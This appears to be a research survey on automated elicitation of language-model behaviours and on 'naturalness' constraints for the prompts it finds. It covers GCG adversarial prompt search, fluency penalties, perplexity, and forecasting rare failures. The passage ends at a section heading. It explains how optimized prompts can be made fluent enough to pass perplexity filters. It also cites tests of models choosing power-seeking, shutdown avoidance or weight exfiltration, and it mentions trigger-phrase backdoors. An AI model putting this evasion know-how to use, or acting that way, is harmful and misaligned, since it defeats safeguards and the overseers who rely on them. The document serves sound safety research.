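# Naturalness constraints on prompts found by automated behavior elicitation

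## How automated searches find prompts, and what "natural" can mean

Behavior elicitation is the search for inputs that make a language model show a specified behavior, such as inventing a fact or agreeing with a false claim. Developers and outside researchers use it to learn what a model will do before its users find out. People can write these tests by hand, but doing so takes time and the tests quickly become outdated. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran tests that other researchers had published in February 2024 and found that models released within a year passed nearly all of them. An automated search still found failures in the newer models.

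An automated search that may use any input often returns strings that nobody would type, or situations that no user would be in. Researchers respond with naturalness constraints, which are penalties, filters or other limits that keep the found inputs close to what real use produces. The literature uses "natural" for several different properties, so judging these constraints requires knowing which property is meant, as well as how the searches work.

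### The parts of an elicitation problem

An elicitation problem has a target model (the model under investigation), a specified behavior, a scorer that checks for the behavior, and a search procedure that generates inputs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that retracts a correct answer when the user objects. The scorer can be a short program that looks for the words "I made a mistake" in the reply, or a second language model that checks the conversation against a written rubric. In their notation, the scorer is a function r that takes the user's messages x and the target's replies y and returns 1 if the behavior occurred and 0 otherwise. The search looks for messages that give r(x, y) = 1.

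Many different messages can usually trigger the behavior, so Huang and colleagues state the goal more generally as finding a prompt distribution (a way of generating prompts) whose samples satisfy the scorer with high probability. They measure the success rate, here the share of generated test cases that trigger the behavior, and the number of queries to the target model. On three tasks, a few thousand queries were enough to reach average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77%.

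A scorer that returns only 1 or 0 gives every failing prompt the same score, so it offers a search little guidance until a prompt succeeds. Many methods therefore use a graded score, which can show that one failing prompt is closer to success than another. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In string elicitation, the target model has to produce an exact piece of text, and the score is the log probability the target gives that text after the prompt. In rubric elicitation, the reply has to fit a description, such as explaining the blue look of veins by deoxygenated blood, and the score is the log probability a judge model gives to the reply fitting that description.

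### Three kinds of search

The oldest of the current methods edit a prompt token by token. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) traces this work to Wallace and colleagues in 2019 and Shin and colleagues in 2020, who showed that such edits can produce unintelligible prompts that still yield a desired output. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

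GCG starts from a sequence of tokens and a loss, typically the negative log probability of the desired output given the prompt. It uses the gradient of the loss to estimate, for every position at once, which token replacements would lower the loss most. Testing every replacement would be far too slow, because a 20-token prompt and a 32,000-token vocabulary allow about 640,000 single-token changes, each of which needs its own run of the model. GCG instead keeps a short list of replacements for each position, draws candidates from the lists at random, runs the model on those candidates to get their true loss, and keeps the best one. It repeats this process, often many times. Computing the gradient requires access to the target model's weights.

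*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) uses a related algorithm, ARCA, to audit models. It scores the prompt and output together, so an auditor can search for a pair with certain properties, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English, without fixing either text in advance.

A different approach is to train an investigator model, a language model that writes prompts to elicit a given behavior. Li and colleagues' investigator receives the desired output and proposes a prompt, and it is trained to favor prompts that make that output more probable. The trained investigator can be reused for many behaviors, so the most compute-intensive part of the search happens only once, during training.

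The remaining kind of search produces whole conversations. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing tool, a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an auditor model plays the user and the environment. The auditor writes the target model's instructions, invents tools and files, answers the target's tool calls, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. The resulting situation can be strange even if every sentence in it reads well.

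### Why the search drifts toward strange inputs

In the basic form of these methods, the prompt affects the score only through the output it produces. For string elicitation, the search maximizes p(y | x), the probability of the output y given the prompt x, without considering p(x), the probability of the prompt itself. A common prompt and one that nobody has ever sent therefore get the same score if they work equally well.

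Ordinary text is also a tiny part of what the search can reach. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. If we generously assume that 100 different tokens would continue the text acceptably at every position, 10^40 of those sequences are ordinary, or one in 10^50. A procedure that swaps tokens based only on their effect on the score has almost no chance of staying within that set.

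*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary prompts often aren't the ones that work best, which removes one reason for a search to return to them. The researchers took 100 harmless instructions, had a model generate 100 replies to each, and used GCG to look for a prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 read the replies and guessed the instruction. They scored each substitute by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the replies to the original and the replies to the substitute, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For an instruction to describe how stars form, GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. GCG's prompt, which was mostly unreadable apart from "of stars", had a divergence of 4.4.

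Starting from arbitrary tokens, GCG did about as well as GPT-4 overall. Starting from GPT-4's guess, it beat that guess on 92% of the instructions, but it typically turned a fluent sentence into unintelligible text. The odd tokens affected the replies, too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder, the replies generally changed more for the optimized prompts than for the originals. The task probably favors odd strings somewhat, because matching a whole distribution of replies is more demanding than eliciting, say, any false statement about veins. Still, the results show that fluent wording has no automatic advantage.

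Searches can drift in ways other than producing gibberish. Some of Li and colleagues' investigator models settled on asking the target to repeat the desired text, which is good English but reveals almost nothing about the target. Huang and colleagues' multi-turn search sent the same message at every turn until they penalized repetition. Jones and colleagues avoided neural toxicity classifiers in their score because the optimizer found texts that fooled the classifier without being toxic. Early versions of Anthropic's auditor asked leading questions and built obviously artificial scenarios. In each case, the search or the model running it found a way to score well that had little to do with the researchers' question.

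### Surprisal and perplexity

Most attempts to hold the search back rely on a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model gives each token a probability in view of the tokens before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a token the model expected has a surprisal near zero and an unexpected one has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token:

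perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, publish probabilities that allow a calculation by hand. Their small model, which looks only at the preceding word, comes from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. For "I want English food", with the end of the sentence counted as a fifth token, the values are these:

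| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The surprisals add up to 10.39, their mean is 2.08, and the exponential of 2.08 gives a perplexity of about 8. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* explains perplexity as a branching factor. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens of a vocabulary at every step would have a perplexity of 32,000, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

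Two-thirds of the total surprisal comes from the word "English". Replacing it with "Chinese" lowers the perplexity to about 5.6, using Jurafsky and Martin's probabilities. Both sentences are equally good English, but the people of Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model used to measure it, including what that model learned from its data. Large language models use far more context than this model does, but the formula is the same, so their perplexity scores also depend on the model.

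### Three meanings of "natural"

When researchers call a prompt natural, they may mean that the text is fluent. They usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text high probability. They may also mean that a person could have written the prompt, so that someone who knows how real users write would not be surprised if one of them had typed it. Or they may mean that inputs of its kind occur in deployment. This last property varies by service because it depends on the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs a model receives in real use and how often each occurs.

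The word "kind" is necessary here because almost every long prompt is unique. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts of whole sentences, since people keep producing new ones, and the same holds for any log of user messages. The exact frequency of a long prompt is therefore not very informative, and an investigator has to ask how often users send prompts that resemble it in the respects that matter. Two investigators can judge differently which respects those are.

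An invented example shows how the meanings come apart. Imagine an assistant on the website of a furniture shop, and this request:

> Please compose a sonnet in which a heron explains the rules of chess to a retired lighthouse keeper.

The sentence is fluent, and a person could certainly have written it. The shop's assistant will hardly ever receive anything like it. Now take another message:

> sofa legs came w wrong scrws need 8 not 6, order nr 40417 thx

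The shop gets messages like this every day, and a person clearly wrote this one. But the misspellings, missing words and order number all have high surprisal, so a fluency measure ranks it well below the heron. The same assistant might also receive automatic notices from a courier's software, which occur constantly in deployment even though no person wrote them.

Text can also be fluent without looking as if a person wrote it. Anthropic compared the user messages that its auditor writes with real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. The auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often and contained 5.8 times as many questions each, even though the auditor was instructed to imitate human typing with lowercase letters and uneven spelling. A single message may be hard to tell from a real user's, but a few hundred together are clearly not from real users.

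Much of the literature switches between these meanings without saying so. To assess how "natural" their prompts are, Jones and colleagues report the prompts' perplexity under a larger model and their own impression from reading them. Li and colleagues add a fluency term to their objective and describe the resulting prompts as human-interpretable. Neither group uses records of what users send.

### Two reasons for wanting it, and an attacker's reason

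An investigator may want natural inputs because the results are meant to be evidence about how a model behaves in deployment. A developer who learns that a model can fail wants to know whether users will encounter the failure, which requires testing the kinds of inputs users send. Fluency and human likeness help only to the extent that they make test inputs more like those.

The other reason is that the investigator has to read what the search returns. Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2, a small early language model, would complete with the names of serving US senators. One result was "Oklahoma Senator", which the model completed with John Cornyn, a senator from Texas. A reader can see the mistake and think of similar prompts to try. A garbled string that led to the same name would give the reader nothing to follow up. For this purpose, the prompt has to be intelligible, but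 it matters little whether anyone would send it.

Attackers also want fluent prompts, because fluency helps them get past filters. Melamed and colleagues mention perplexity filters, which reject text that is too hard to predict, among the defenses against optimized prompts. Li and colleagues say they include a fluency term in their objective because gibberish prompts are "easy to detect and defend against". The same term can serve both attackers and investigators, which may be why papers seldom separate the two aims. But an attacker only needs the prompt to be fluent enough to pass the filter, however unlikely an ordinary user would be to write it. A strict enough filter on the furniture shop's website would accept the heron prompt and reject the message from the customer with the wrong screws.

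## Why an unnatural input is weak evidence about deployment

A successful search finds an input that makes the target model misbehave. To estimate how often the model will misbehave in deployment, a developer also needs to know how often that input or similar ones will occur there, which the search does not measure.

### Counting bad responses

Suppose that a service will receive n queries, each an independent draw from the deployment distribution. Let p(x) be the probability that a query is exactly the input x, and let q(x) be the probability that the target model responds badly to x. The expected number of bad responses is

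n × Σₓ p(x) q(x)

where the sum covers every possible input. A search that finds an input with a high q(x) has measured one term of this sum. No term can be negative, so n × p(x) × q(x) for that input is a lower bound on the total. The bound is correct, but it is usually so close to zero that it tells the developer nothing.

GCG might build a 20-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If users were as likely to send that string as any other of that length, its probability p(x) would be about 10^-90. A billion queries would then produce about 10^-81 bad responses from it on average, even if the string worked every time.

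A fluent prompt is also very unlikely to appear in deployment. The probability of a text is its perplexity raised to the power of minus its number of tokens, so a 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 has a probability of 20^-20, or about 10^-26. A billion queries would be expected to include it about 10^-17 times. A fluency penalty that led the search to this prompt instead of one with a probability of 10^-90 would have raised the probability by 64 orders of magnitude, but the expected count would still be practically zero.

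These figures use a language model's probability as a stand-in for p(x), but the frequencies of prompts on real services differ from those probabilities. People often send "thanks", and software may send the same template thousands of times a day. A developer can check the logs for how often such inputs occur. But automated searches rarely return them, and almost any other prompt of a sentence or more occurs word for word too rarely to matter.

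The total probability of the similar inputs on which the behavior persists can matter. Let K be a kind of request, P(K) the share of queries that belong to it, and q(K) the average chance of a bad response within it, with each input weighted by how often users send it. Over n queries, requests of this kind produce n × P(K) × q(K) bad responses on average. If they make up 1 in 100,000 of a billion queries, users will send 10,000 of them, and if the model responds badly to 2%, it will give 200 bad responses.

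| What the search found | Share of queries | Chance of a bad response | Bad responses in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated string of 20 tokens | 10^-90 | 100% | 10^-81 |
| One fluent prompt of 20 tokens | 10^-26 | 100% | 10^-17 |
| A kind of request | 10^-5 | 2% | 200 |

A kind of request can make up a measurable share of queries, even when each wording is very improbable, because there are so many ways to word it. If each wording has a probability of about 10^-26, a share of 1 in 100,000 takes about 10^21 wordings, or roughly eleven acceptable choices at each of 20 positions. The neighbors of a gibberish string are also gibberish, so their combined probability remains negligible. Even if all 640,000 or so single-token changes to the string worked as well as the original and were about as improbable, the expected number of times any of them would appear in a billion queries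 would be below 10^-75. Fluency therefore helps mainly because a fluent prompt may have neighbors that people actually send.

Describing an isolated prompt more broadly doesn't make it stronger evidence about deployment. Suppose the request for a sonnet about a heron made the furniture shop's assistant misbehave. Calling it "a request for creative writing" increases P(K), but if the assistant handles all other creative writing well, q(K) falls by the same factor and P(K)q(K) stays the same.

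Even prompts written by real users can mislead if they were selected for causing failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies as a forecast for the new model's deployment. For comparison, they used an existing OpenAI test set of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

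Among misbehaviors whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is little better than chance. The number of cases is small because the comparison covers only categories of disallowed content. Still, unnatural wording can't explain the gap, since both sets came from real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about automated searches, which show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failing inputs are.

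### Testing whether the behavior persists

An investigator can estimate q(K) without access to user logs by rewording the found prompt many times and checking how often the behavior returns. The rewordings must keep the request the same, and whoever writes them must not try to provoke the behavior, since that would amount to a second search. The investigator then samples several replies to each rewording and compares the share that show the behavior with the share for the original prompt.

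*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives an example of the procedure. The researchers asked models which of two things to protect first, such as a dog and a watercolor left out in the rain. They paraphrased 262 prompts, sampled four replies to each paraphrase, and checked 50 paraphrases by hand for changes in meaning. Their confidence intervals accounted for some prompts being variants of one another. They found no statistically reliable shift in four models, but note that this result covers only the paraphrases they tested.

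A rewording can also accidentally add a new cause of the behavior. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) varied a model's instructions from prohibitive to permissive, with one formal and one conversational rewording of each version. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and checked that no rewording mentioned rewards or penalties, which the study varied separately. On one task, the three wordings gave similar estimates of how much the instructions mattered, with slopes of 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078.

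Other behaviors depend much more on the wording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested what AI agents do when left to direct themselves in public-service scenarios. Most behaviors recurred when the researchers reworded the prompt, but in one model, what they call boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to almost none. Testing only the original wording would have shown this tendency, but not that an ordinary change of phrasing nearly removes it.

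Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report the largest shifts, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated each rewording's chance of getting a harmful reply. Because some of these chances are tiny, they sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the target model and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, importance sampling, needs far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails. Rewording a request could shift the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the chance went from about 1 in a million to 19% under the most harmful rewording.

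By contrast, *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use stored memories about a user, paraphrased 50 samples and found fairly stable failure rates. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 36% to 34% on one type of failure, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 68% to 76%, a difference of four samples. These results probably conflict less than they seem to. A failure rate of 36% can't rise by several orders of magnitude the way a rate of 1 in a million can. Also, the 19% for Phi-4 is the highest of 25 values.

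An automated search reports the best of thousands of candidate prompts, so rewordings of the reported prompt will tend to elicit the behavior less often, even when that kind of request causes real trouble. A drop in the success rate is therefore no reason to dismiss the finding. Its importance depends on how often the rewordings still elicit the behavior.

Measuring a low rate takes many samples. In the worked example, the model responds badly to 2% of the requests. If an investigator samples one reply to each of 25 rewordings, the chance of seeing no bad response is 0.98^25, or about 60%. The investigator would need about 150 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad response.

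Small edits test only whether a behavior depends on the exact string. The investigator deletes a token, swaps a word for a synonym or changes the punctuation, then checks whether the behavior disappears. Melamed and colleagues did this with single-token replacements. If the behavior survives, the result covers only close variants of the string, and close variants of gibberish add almost nothing to the behavior's expected count in deployment.

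An investigator can't paraphrase gibberish in the usual way, because it has no agreed meaning to preserve. A naturalness constraint therefore helps in practice by producing prompts that the investigator can put through a paraphrase test.

Neither test measures P(K). A behavior can persist across every rewording of a request even if no user ever makes that request. To estimate P(K), the investigator still needs records of real use or a sample that resembles them.

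### Forecasting from a smaller sample

With a representative sample of queries, an investigator can estimate how often a behavior occurs without searching for prompts at all. But a developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it on billions, so a failure on one query in a million will probably not appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from the test queries that come closest to failing. (Erik Jones, the first author, also led the work on ARCA.)

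They measure q(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for every query in the sample. A query that gets a good response on the first try may still have a q(x) of 1 in 10,000. They convert each value to a score,

ψ = −log(−log q(x))

and take the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 queries, roughly 1 query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and roughly 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.

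The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the share of queries above a high score ψ, written S(ψ), approximately follows

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

so a plot of log S(ψ) against the score is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten points, set S(ψ) to 1/n, and solve for ψ. The result is a forecast for the worst of n queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the maxima approach.

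On the original scale, the line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the worst q(x) by the same factor. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has a q(x) of 10^-6 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the top 1-in-10,000 query and about 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for the top 1-in-100,000 query. A developer who sampled one reply per query would probably see no failures in the test, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

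Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest q(x) among the deployment queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose q(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once, and it is closely related to the expected number of bad responses. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, the expected number is 1 and the aggregate risk is 63%.

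The experiments tested the method on two groups of behaviors. For misuse, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and the experiments mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would give a specific harmful answer. For misaligned actions, the experiments used about 100,000 generated system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular use. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the bad option in two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its weights or important information elsewhere.

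The baseline fits a normal distribution to all of the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Jones and colleagues report the following mean errors, in orders of magnitude:

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
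| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The worst-query forecasts for misuse were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute errors stayed below 0.02. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

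Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. They had a model write both and did not test what happens when the distribution shifts. They also explain that searching for the worst prompt is not a substitute for forecasting, because an optimizer can find failures that are too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input.

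The forecast did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. According to their analysis, one possible cause is a kind of input that is too rare to appear in the test sample but common enough to appear in deployment, so the fitted line describes only the other inputs. The forecast can also be too low because the highest probabilities rise faster than the fitted line predicts.

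Eshra and colleagues use another method to estimate the probability of rare failures. It finds inputs on which the behavior is fairly severe, searches near them for more severe cases, and repeats. It estimates what share of inputs passes each step and multiplies the shares, which gives a probability from as few as 200 evaluations. But the method generates inputs by picking random points in a language model's embedding space, the numerical space in which the model represents tokens, and converting each point to the nearest tokens. The probability applies to inputs generated this way, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

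### Adversarial users

Some users send strange inputs to make the model misbehave. Once someone posts a working string online, its probability under a language model no longer indicates how often users will send it. If 1,000 people each paste it into a service once and it works half the time, it produces 500 bad responses, more than the kind of request in the worked example does.

For determined attackers, the relevant quantity is the highest q(x) they can reach with their time, access and computing power, rather than the average over ordinary queries. They keep trying until something works, and they may run the same search as the investigator. A gibberish string that an investigator found in an afternoon with public tools is therefore good evidence about the highest q(x) attackers can reach.

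A small amount of adversarial traffic can also make a forecast inaccurate. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has to keep a password secret while users try to extract it. GCG prompts made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast from the test sample was too low.

This objection holds for claims about security, such as the claim that a safeguard fails against someone with a certain level of skill and access, but not for claims about what ordinary users will encounter. Even security claims should account for the attacker's access, because an attacker without the target model's weights can't run GCG on it and has to rely on a string found on another model, which may not work on the target.

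Attackers may not need unnatural inputs, either. A patient attacker may find it easier to repeat a plain request than to run an optimizer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

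### A strange string as proof that something exists

A single input, however improbable, is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something. Similarly, if a model solves a problem that its developer believed it could not solve, the solution still counts even if the prompt was odd. A model may also have been trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary users would never type the phrase, so its expected count would be close to zero until the person who planted it decided to use it.

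For such claims, the investigator has to show that the output came from the model and not from the prompt. This is a serious problem for optimized strings, because twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 300 bits of information, in principle enough to specify about 70 tokens of ordinary text at a perplexity of 20. A search that adjusts the string toward one short output may encode that output in a form no reader would recognize. Jones and colleagues removed queries that contained the keyword of the harmful answer, but this filter would miss a query that encoded the answer in another form. The evidence is stronger when the model produces much more than the search's target text, such as correct answers to follow-up questions.

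An unnatural input still shows that the model can produce the behavior, and if the failure is severe enough, a developer may reasonably act on that without knowing its frequency. Williams and colleagues say that developers need stress tests alongside their simulations, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. A search can find such a failure, but the developer can't tell from the search whether it will happen once in 10 million conversations or never.

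### Unnatural text that carries meaning

A string that looks like gibberish to a person may affect a model much as an ordinary sentence would. Melamed and colleagues' optimized prompts are some evidence for this, since they produced replies similar to those produced by ordinary instructions. If the model processes the string much as it would a normal request, it may also fail on that request, which users might well send.

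In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much meaning such strings can carry. They used a search similar to GCG to turn ordinary passages into odd-looking strings that two small models would translate back into the originals. They gave these strings to five other models and asked plain-English questions about the content. For comparison, they also used the original passages and copies with the words shuffled and special characters mixed in.

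| Average accuracy of the five other models | Original | Shuffled copy | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about invented entities | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple math problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimized strings clearly preserved more than a shuffled list of words did, and the effect carried over to models not used in the search. Much of the effect depended on words retained from the original passage. When Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's internal representation changed, tokens from the original generally mattered more than the others. Excluding those tokens from the search made the strings much less effective.

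The strings in the study were also selected for being translatable. A search for bad behavior doesn't select for this, so the strings it finds may carry far less meaning, or a meaning unrelated to the behavior. The study shows that unnatural strings can carry meaning, but not how often the strings from an ordinary elicitation search do.

An investigator can check whether an unnatural string is an isolated input by having several models translate it, then testing the translations and their paraphrases. If the behavior persists, the developer has evidence about a kind of request that people might make. If the translations get good responses, the odd tokens probably caused the behavior, which would make the string an isolated input. This result isn't conclusive, because the translations may have lost the detail that caused the failure. GPT-4o answered 95% of the math problems correctly in their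 original form and 53% from the optimized strings, so even strings selected for their meaning can lose much of it.

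## Fluency penalties inside the search

The most direct way to keep a search close to ordinary text is to lower the score of strange text. A search with a fluency penalty gives each candidate prompt x an elicitation score E(x), such as the log probability of the desired output, and subtracts a multiple of the prompt's mean surprisal S(x):

J(x) = E(x) − λ × S(x)

The weight λ determines how much elicitation the search gives up for more predictable text. With λ = 0, the prompt's predictability has no effect on the search, as in GCG. Papers often call S(x) the cross-entropy of the prompt, and some reverse the objective's signs and minimize it as a loss.

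### What the weight does

Suppose a search must choose between two candidate prompts. Candidate A gives the desired output a log probability of −2 and has a mean surprisal of 9. Candidate B gives the output a log probability of −5 and has a mean surprisal of 4. A makes the output about 20 times as probable as B does, but A's perplexity is about 8,100 and B's is about 55.

| λ | J for A | J for B | Preferred |
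|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −5 | A |
| 0.3 | −4.7 | −6.2 | A |
| 0.6 | −7.4 | −7.4 | tie |
| 1 | −11 | −9 | B |

B is 3 points worse on elicitation and 5 points better on surprisal, so the preferred candidate changes at λ = 3/5, or 0.6.

When E(x) is log p(y | x), probability theory suggests setting λ to the number of tokens in the prompt. J(x) then equals log p(y | x) + log p(x), the joint log probability of the prompt and the output, so the best prompt is the one most likely to have preceded that output under the language model. Researchers usually choose much lower weights, so their searches accept prompts that are far less probable under the model.

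Weights from different studies are hard to compare. Some studies multiply the weight by the prompt's total surprisal instead of its mean, so a weight of 0.05 on a 20-token prompt is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. Elicitation scores also have different scales, so a weight that makes the penalty outweigh one score may have little effect with another.

### One step of the search

With a penalty, GCG computes the gradient of J instead of the elicitation score alone, so both parts of J affect which replacement tokens it considers. It then keeps the candidate with the best J. Using the target model to score fluency takes the least compute, because a language model assigns a probability to every token of the prompt while computing its output, so a single run provides both parts.

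Replacing a token changes its own surprisal and that of every later token, since their context has changed. An edit that lowers the total surprisal of a 20-token prompt by 10 lowers the mean by 0.5. With λ = 0.6, that edit improves J only if it lowers the elicitation term by less than 0.3.

Editing one token at a time makes some fluent prompts hard to reach. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, point out that an important word may consist of two tokens, and that replacing either one alone makes the text much less fluent, possibly without improving elicitation. If a model splits "snowman" and "rainbow" into two tokens each, for example, a search can get from one to the other only through "rainman" or "snowbow". A strong fluency penalty rejects both, so the search stays at "snowman" even if "rainbow" would score better.

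In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a second language model periodically makes larger changes to the prompts. In one version of the search, GPT-4o proposes new prompts based on the current ones every 50 steps. In another, every 15 steps, the search keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the score and a random quarter of the others, and a model that can fill gaps in a text rewrites the rest.

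Graham and colleagues tested these searches on internal features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a pattern in the text, such as a particular language. The elicitation score is the strength of the response. Among outputs with acceptable fluency, the version with GPT-4o found a stronger prompt than the ordinary penalized search for 57% of the features and a weaker one for 38%. For the gap-filling version, the figures were 60% and 37%.

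### Results from 2022 and 2023

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced a penalized search called FluentPrompt in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. They were looking for short prompts that would help GPT-2 classify the text that followed (movie reviews, Amazon product reviews and news stories), not for prompts that caused misbehavior.

FluentPrompt moves the numerical representation of each prompt token along the gradient, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and replaces the result with the nearest real token after every step. It minimizes a quantity called the energy:

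energy = −λ_task × log p(correct label | prompt, text) − λ_fluency × log p(prompt)

The two weights add up to 1, so raising the fluency weight lowers the task weight. For 10-token prompts, Shi and colleagues compared a fluency weight of 0 with one of 0.003, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.03.

| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Log-perplexity without penalty | Log-perplexity with penalty |
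|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.0 | 10.1 |

Accuracy rose on all three tasks with the penalty. The large gain on Amazon reviews is probably due more to the failure of the unpenalized search on that task than to the penalty itself. GPT-2 classified 75.8% of those reviews correctly with no added prompt. Shi and colleagues tried five fluency weights and reported the best one, 0.003. It was the lowest of the five, so stronger penalties apparently did less well.

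The penalized prompts were still far from fluent on average. Assuming natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 10 is a perplexity of about 22,000, and a model choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a log-perplexity of 10.8. The paper's individual examples look much more fluent. One five-token prompt for movie reviews, *Kubrick, "The Shining*, has a perplexity of 13.1 and an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 87.6% for an unpenalized prompt with a perplexity above a million. The Kubrick prompt is readable, but hardly anyone would write it to get a review classified.

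In 2023, Melamed and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to their search for prompts that reproduce the replies to a harmless instruction. They compared penalized and unpenalized runs of GCG that started from GPT-4's guesses. The penalized prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but for 70% of the instructions the unpenalized prompt came closer to the original's effect. The penalty removed only part of the search's gain over GPT-4's guesses, which the penalized search beat on 81% of the instructions and the unpenalized search on 92%.

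Having fewer strange tokens did not make the prompts readable. For the instruction "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the penalized search started from a perfectly good question by GPT-4 and turned it into word fragments around the words "more eco". This reduced the divergence from the original's replies from 11.2 to 2.2. The weight explains why the search accepted the change. Melamed and colleagues multiplied the prompt's total surprisal by 0.05, so a 9-point drop in divergence was worth up to 180 points of additional surprisal. They also tried weights from 0.01 to 1 and found a trade-off between readability and the match to the original. (The loss printed in the paper has the wrong sign on the penalty and would reward strange prompts, but the results suggest that the search itself used the right one.)

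They also removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens from the search, which did not appear in a collection of English text. This got rid of the special characters with no statistically reliable effect on the match. But the remaining tokens are pieces of English words, and the search could still combine them into nonsense.

### Trying a range of weights

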